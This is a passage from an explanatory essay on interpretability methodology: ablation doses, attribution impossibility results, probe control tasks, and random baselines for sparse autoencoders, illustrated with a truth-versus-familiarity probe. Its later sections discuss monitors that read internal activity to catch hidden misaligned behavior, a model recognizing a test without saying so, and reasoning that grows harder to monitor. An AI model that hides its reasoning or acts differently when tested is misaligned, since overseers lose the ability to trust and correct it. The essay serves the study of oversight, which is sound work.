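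*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. The researchers gave four language models pairs of true and false statements and measured how strongly each model favored the correct verdict. One or two neurons per model accounted for slightly more than half of that preference. The researchers then changed the activity of these core neurons by controlled amounts. On their scale, a dose of +1 is a neuron's normal activity, −1 is its activity on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between.

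Standard ablations apply different doses on different prompts. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which pushes it further toward "false" than the false statement does. Setting it to 2 would remove only the difference between the two statements, and with it the neuron's information about truth.

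Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded to the core neurons roughly in proportion to the dose. Of these, 16 passed the signal on and 52 worked against it. Many of the opposing components pushed against the correct verdict even in the unmodified model, and they pushed less as the core signal weakened. On this account, a constant opposing force eases off, which looks like a backup switching on. The proportional response holds only within the normal range of activity. The researchers also chose the components for their links to words about truth, so the share that oppose the signal may differ elsewhere.

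If a later component offsets a neuron's contribution, a small effect after ablation can be accurate. A neuron might directly add 3 to the score for the correct verdict while causing a later component to subtract 2. Deleting the neuron then lowers the score by only 1, which is its true net effect. Venkataramani and colleagues left unemployment out of their model of plant closures for a similar reason.

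### One behavior, several explanations

Even perfect experimental results may not identify a single mechanism. In the county network with two hidden units, an analyst could attribute the prediction for X = 1 to either unit, and each description would reproduce the output exactly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found this kind of ambiguity in small trained networks. Several circuits reproduced a network's behavior without error, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and more than one algorithm matched the internal computation perfectly under the standard intervention test. The researchers could still establish how the network responded to its inputs, but the usual criteria did not give them a unique account of how it produced those responses.

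Input attributions have a more basic weakness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of functions of individual features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Their theorem concerns an analyst who uses only a feature's score to decide between two possible behaviors, such as whether the prediction rises or falls as the feature increases. If the model could be any reasonably flexible network, then

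sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where the two terms are the analyst's worst-case rates of correctly recognizing each behavior. A coin flip also gives a total of 1, so the score guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The proof constructs models that have the same score but behave differently near the input. Suppose predicted deaths depend only on unemployment, which is 4 percent in the baseline county and 8 percent in the county of interest. One model predicts 20 deaths at every rate. Another predicts 20 at 4 percent, falls steadily to 10 at 6 percent, and then climbs by 5 deaths per percentage point, reaching 20 again at 8 percent. By completeness, unemployment's score is 20 − 20 = 0 in both models. Yet one more point of unemployment would leave the first model's prediction unchanged and add 5 deaths to the second's.

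Attribution methods might work better on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard data sets. They tested whether SHAP and integrated gradients could identify which way a feature moved the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. Both methods performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

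The theorem does not apply to linear models, which is why all the scores agreed for 1.6X + Z. Where it does apply, a simple alternative is to change the feature many times and record the output. For the two unemployment models, running each at 7, 8 and 9 percent would be enough. This takes more computation, and the analyst must decide in advance which changes matter. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds a second impossibility result, for very simple functions of correlated features. But it finds that scores for groups of features can avoid the problem, much as joint permutation did for the two proxies of fentanyl.

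### Causal claims and useful predictions

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should state exactly which quantity they want to know, which interventions they allow, and which alternative explanations their evidence cannot rule out. It uses refusal as an example. If a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can predict refusals from one layer, then that layer contains information about refusal. The layer may still not produce the refusal, because an earlier layer could affect both the refusal and the activity the probe reads. The earlier layer would be a confounder, but unlike the fentanyl supply, it is one the analyst can manipulate. Overwriting the later layer's activity shows whether refusals depend on it, at least for the prompts tested.

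Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. For instance, activation patching results were often described with phrases like "the circuit," which implies that there is only one. The count depends on how literally one reads verbs such as "encodes," and the researchers blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

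Some practitioners think a full causal account is the wrong goal for now. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes their team's move away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team prefers to choose a measurable task connected to a safety goal, try the simplest methods first, and develop complex ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites work at Anthropic on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, in which adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity worked better than more elaborate methods.

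Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail later. The pneumonia network illustrates this, since it did very well on new images from its training hospitals. But the pragmatic approach is reasonable when prediction is the only goal. A monitor that flags dangerous behavior can rely on a proxy, and so can a health department distributing naloxone.

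It would be harder to notice that a proxy had stopped working in an AI monitor than in an overdose model. A health department eventually learns where people died, but a monitor's operators may never find out which cases of hidden misbehavior it missed. They therefore have more reason to test it under changed conditions before relying on it.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, toward monitoring for misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words and toward finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. Monitoring needs reliable predictions, but finding a root cause requires causal evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces one of the company's newer tools, which translates a model's internal activity into readable text.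 In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the team used it to find signs that the model had recognized a test without mentioning it, and checked these findings with other methods. Such a sign can justify a closer look at a test result. To show that recognizing the test changed the model's behavior, researchers would also have to alter that internal activity, or the cues in the prompt, and see whether the behavior changed.

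## Control tests for the internal features of AI models

Overwriting part of a model's internal activity can show that the model uses it, but not what it represents. Researchers judge that when they name the activity, and they may call a pattern "truth" or "deception" because it appears when the concept does. If the pattern tracks something else that usually accompanies the concept, it is a proxy and the name is wrong.

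### A truth probe that reads familiarity

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents truth. They collect 1,000 statements, half of them true, and train a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. People repeat true statements more often than false ones. In this example, 90 percent of the true statements but only 10 percent of the false ones are familiar, meaning similar sentences appeared many times in the model's training text.

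| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 50 |
| False | 50 | 450 |

A probe that detects only familiarity labels every familiar statement true and every other statement false, so it labels 900 of the 1,000 correctly. On a balanced set, with equal numbers in the four cells, it is right only half the time, because it labels common misconceptions true, such as the claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains, and obscure facts false.

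Ablation would not reveal that the probe detects familiarity instead of truth. The probe responds to one direction in the model's internal activity, which is a particular combination of its units. If the model tends to agree with familiar statements, deleting that direction will change its answers to true-or-false questions. This shows that the model uses the direction, but the direction still encodes familiarity. Activation patching has the same problem if the true and false statements in each pair also differ in familiarity.

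A negative control for this probe would be a label that familiarity affects but truth cannot. Most control tests in AI interpretability instead run a method on random networks or random labels, where the method should find nothing. These tests can also work as negative controls, but only for some confounders.

### Saliency maps of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several saliency-map methods for image classifiers. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting with the layers nearest the output, and redrew the maps. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them, which left it no better than guessing on new images. A map that shows what a network has learned should change in both tests.

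Maps of plain gradients changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a trained network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network was random, but the signs of the scores soon had no correlation with the original ones.

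This test meets both conditions for a negative control if the suspected confounder is the outlines in the image. The map of a fully random network can't be affected by anything the network learned, but it can still be affected by outlines. The test does not work for confounders that a network learns to use in training. For example, the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied had learned to use differences between hospitals. Randomizing its weights would destroy that ability, so a map that highlighted a hospital's marks would change, and the method would pass the test.

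Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images. When images contained more than one object but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The irrelevant object is a useful control because it also has outlines but cannot affect the correct label.

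### Random labels for probes

A probe can score well by memorizing its training data instead of reading something the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In its control task, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

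| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached its score largely by memorizing words. The control also changes the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent) but had higher selectivity there (31.4).

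The control task meets both conditions if the suspected confounder is memorization, since grammar doesn't affect the random tags and memorization helps a probe learn them. It doesn't work if the suspected confounder is familiarity. If the 1,000 statements were about cities, researchers could give each city a random label. A probe that detects only familiarity would score about 50 percent on those labels, so its selectivity would be 40 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets high selectivity as a sign that the model "genuinely encodes" the property, but here it would show only that the probe had not memorized the cities.

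Low selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model. The probe scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech tags, which made it look like the least selective in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers question the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. A model's internal activity identifies each word, so it contains what a probe needs to look up the word's random tag.

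*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on internal states saved from a model's step-by-step reasoning, to predict which states will succeed when patched in. Position is a confounder because states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other information. All 50 main probes outperformed the shuffled-label control, with an average gain in AUC of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. The probes therefore detect something besides position, though it could be another confounder, such as how easy the problem was.

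Researchers could test the truth probe the same way by shuffling the "true" and "false" labels separately within the familiar and unfamiliar statements. Ninety percent of familiar statements would still be labeled "true," so a probe that detects only familiarity would still score 90 percent. Its selectivity would fall from 40 points to zero, which is correct because the probe doesn't detect truth. But researchers can run this test only if they already suspect that familiarity matters and can measure it.

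### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at a time. There can be tens of thousands of features, too many to describe by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from the passages where it is most active. A feature's auto-interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can use that description to predict where the feature is active.

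In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. When they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, instead of the word's usual vector, the scores fell to near chance.

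High scores therefore seem to require a consistent link between words and internal activity, which a random network preserves. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing. Most features in the random networks were like this, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average scores can fail to show anything extra that sparse autoencoders find in trained models.

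Comparing a model's features with those of a random network is a good control if the suspected confounder is the words themselves. A feature named "deception" that merely responds to the word "lie" could also turn up in a random network. A feature that responds to stories about liars probably could not, so it would pass the comparison even though "deception" is the wrong name for it too.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language models intact and restricted the autoencoders. They fixed the feature directions at random values in one version, fixed the patterns that activate the features at random values in another, and let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start in a third. The restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on auto-interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and concept detection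 (0.69 against 0.72).

Features with largely random directions also did as well at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. If such features can do this, a successful edit is weak evidence that a feature's name is correct.

The baselines are less random than they may sound, though. The most successful one only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting directions, so training could determine up to 36 percent of each direction's squared length. With completely fixed directions, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62. With fixed activation patterns, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 for auto-interpretability.

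Korznikov and colleagues also trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activity generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four reproduced about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders could fit the data well without finding most of the features that generated it, just as a random forest can predict deaths well from a proxy without identifying their causes.

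Testing many features also risks false positives. One of the autoencoders in the study has 73,728 features. If a researcher tested each one for a connection to "truth" and none had any, about 74 would still pass at the 0.001 level by chance.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

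*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar false discoveries, and proposes repeating each analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks each time:

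| What the probe predicts | Model | Comparison with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia 160M | Final layers clearly better |

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, so the usual comparison with guessing would have counted every layer as a success. But random layers don't erase the words, and a review that contains "awful" is probably negative. Comparing trained layers with random ones therefore measures what the trained layers add, rather than whether the information is present. Similarly, Pythia's word vectors accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in places' coordinates before any layer processed them. Random layers reduced this to about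 38 percent, while the trained layers increased it slightly.

The truth probe would probably pass a comparison with a network that has random weights. An untrained network has no record of which statements are common, so a probe trained on it would score about 50 percent, compared with 90 percent for the real model. Models often split rare names into more pieces, so a random network might still reveal a little about familiarity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this type of error, a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, among four ways interpretability can fail. It suggests that comparisons with suitable alternative networks can address much of the problem. For the truth probe, a suitable network would have to keep information about familiarity and remove information about truth, but random weights remove both.

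### Omitted variables in text

Sensitivity analysis is also possible for text. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) estimates how one attribute of a text affects its readers. For example, funny film scripts tend to be optimistic, so simply comparing them with unfunny ones mixes the effects of humor and optimism. The method estimates the effect of humor alone by giving the rest of the text the same distribution in both groups.

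Lin and colleagues consider data sets that assign texts to readers at random, so any confounder must be in the text itself. Nobody can adjust for everything in a text, however. Analysts have to use a summary, such as a list of word categories or a language model's numerical representation, and whatever the summary leaves out is an omitted variable. The resulting bias has a limit:

size of bias ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

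Here σ is the typical error when predicting the reader's response from the attribute and the summary, and ν measures how extreme the weights must be to make the two groups of texts comparable. C_Y and C_D are the analyst's assumptions about how much the omitted parts of the text would add to the prediction and to the weights. A more detailed summary usually reduces σ but can increase ν, because it may almost determine whether the attribute is present.

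A language model can replace the reader, with a named feature's activity as the response. Suppose the "truth" feature has an activity of 1 for familiar statements and 0 for others. Its average activity is then 0.8 higher for true statements than for false ones. If the summary leaves out familiarity, σ is 0.3 and ν is 2. The robustness value of Lin and colleagues is the estimate divided by σ × ν, or 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. The omitted variable would need a C_Y × C_D of at least 1.33 to explain the whole difference.

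Familiarity is exactly that strong. It explains all the remaining activity, so C_Y is 1. Adding it to the summary raises ν² from 4 to 11.1, which corresponds to a C_D of √(7.1/4) = 1.33. Adjusting for it gives the correct estimate, 0. But without a measure of familiarity, a researcher could not tell whether 1.33 was reassuring. In the example county model, the same calculation gives 1.33 for the proxy, X, and only 0.75 for the real cause, Z.

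Lin and colleagues report that their robustness value predicted accuracy well in data with known effects. One test used Amazon reviews whose simulated "helpful" votes depended on ten categories of words. The result is encouraging for comparing summaries of a text, but it doesn't show that the value can detect a close proxy that every summary leaves out.

### Balancing the data

The direct remedy is to train the probe on statements for which truth and familiarity are unrelated. This can help even if the model represents truth. Suppose its internal activity contains an exact record of familiarity and a noisy truth signal. The truth signal equals +1 or −1 plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The most accurate probe for the original 1,000 statements uses both the familiarity record and the truth signal.

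| Probe | Accuracy on the original mix | Accuracy on balanced statements |
|---|---|---|
| Reads familiarity only | 90% | 50% |
| Most accurate on the original mix | 93% | 72% |
| Trained on balanced statements | 84% | 84% |

The probe that scores best on the original data labels 54 percent of familiar falsehoods as true. Training on balanced statements lowers accuracy on the original data by 9 points but produces a probe that responds only to the truth signal. A researcher who chose probes by their accuracy on the original data would reject the probe trained on balanced statements.

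Balancing the original 1,000 statements would leave only 200, because the two smallest cells have 50 each. The researcher could instead keep all 1,000 and give the statements in the small cells nine times the weight, but the result would depend heavily on those 100 statements. A better option, which county researchers lack, is to write more obscure truths and collect more common misconceptions. The language researcher still has to know that familiarity is the problem, and balancing for it would not correct for other things that correlate with truth, such as a neutral tone or agreement with expert opinion.

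### How Anthropic uses such tools

According to Lindsey, Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behavior as it happens, in training and in deployment. The update treats it as urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity. Evaluation should include control tests, because a monitor whose labels are proxies could do well on typical examples and still miss the behavior it was built to catch.

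These tools are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behavior also often depend on the model's internal state when it acted, so mislabeling a feature could lead to a wrong account of an incident.

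The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce full sentences, which can be wrong in the same way as a one-word label. One copy of the model describes the internal activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions. A description that mentions truth could therefore help reconstruct activity that only tracks familiarity, because truth and familiarity are usually correlated.

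The team therefore checks its findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompt. Agreement between two techniques is weak support if both learned from data with the same imbalance, since both could be detecting familiarity rather than the named concept. Varying the prompt is a stronger check if the new prompts separate that concept from its likely proxies.

### A control outcome for "truth"

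A true negative control for the truth probe could use questions, which are neither true nor false. The control outcome would be whether a question is common or rare in the kind of text on which the model was trained. If the truth signal averages zero for questions, the three probes would give these results:

| Probe | Common questions labeled "true" | Rare questions labeled "true" |
|---|---|---|
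| Reads familiarity only | 100% | 0% |
| Most accurate on the original mix | 86% | 14% |
| Trained on balanced statements | 50% | 50% |

The test flags both probes that rely on familiarity, including the one that also detects truth, so a flagged probe may still detect the concept it is named after.

Questions can presuppose claims. For example, asking why the sky is blue presupposes that it is blue. Common questions may have true presuppositions more often than rare ones, so a real truth feature could respond differently to the two groups, and the test might wrongly flag it. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing questions that presuppose very little.

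A familiarity probe could also pass the test if the model represents familiar questions differently from familiar statements. To check, researchers could train a second probe to detect familiarity in statements and test it on questions. If it doesn't work there, the control probably does not share the confounder, so passing the test means little.

Good controls are harder to find for some of the features that matter most for monitoring. Suppose researchers name a feature "recognizes a test" but suspect that it only responds to exam-like wording. They could check whether it is active when real users paste in their homework. If it is, the feature may be responding to the wording, or the model may be treating the homework as a test. Researchers can look up whether a statement is true, but they have no independent record of which prompts a model treats as tests.
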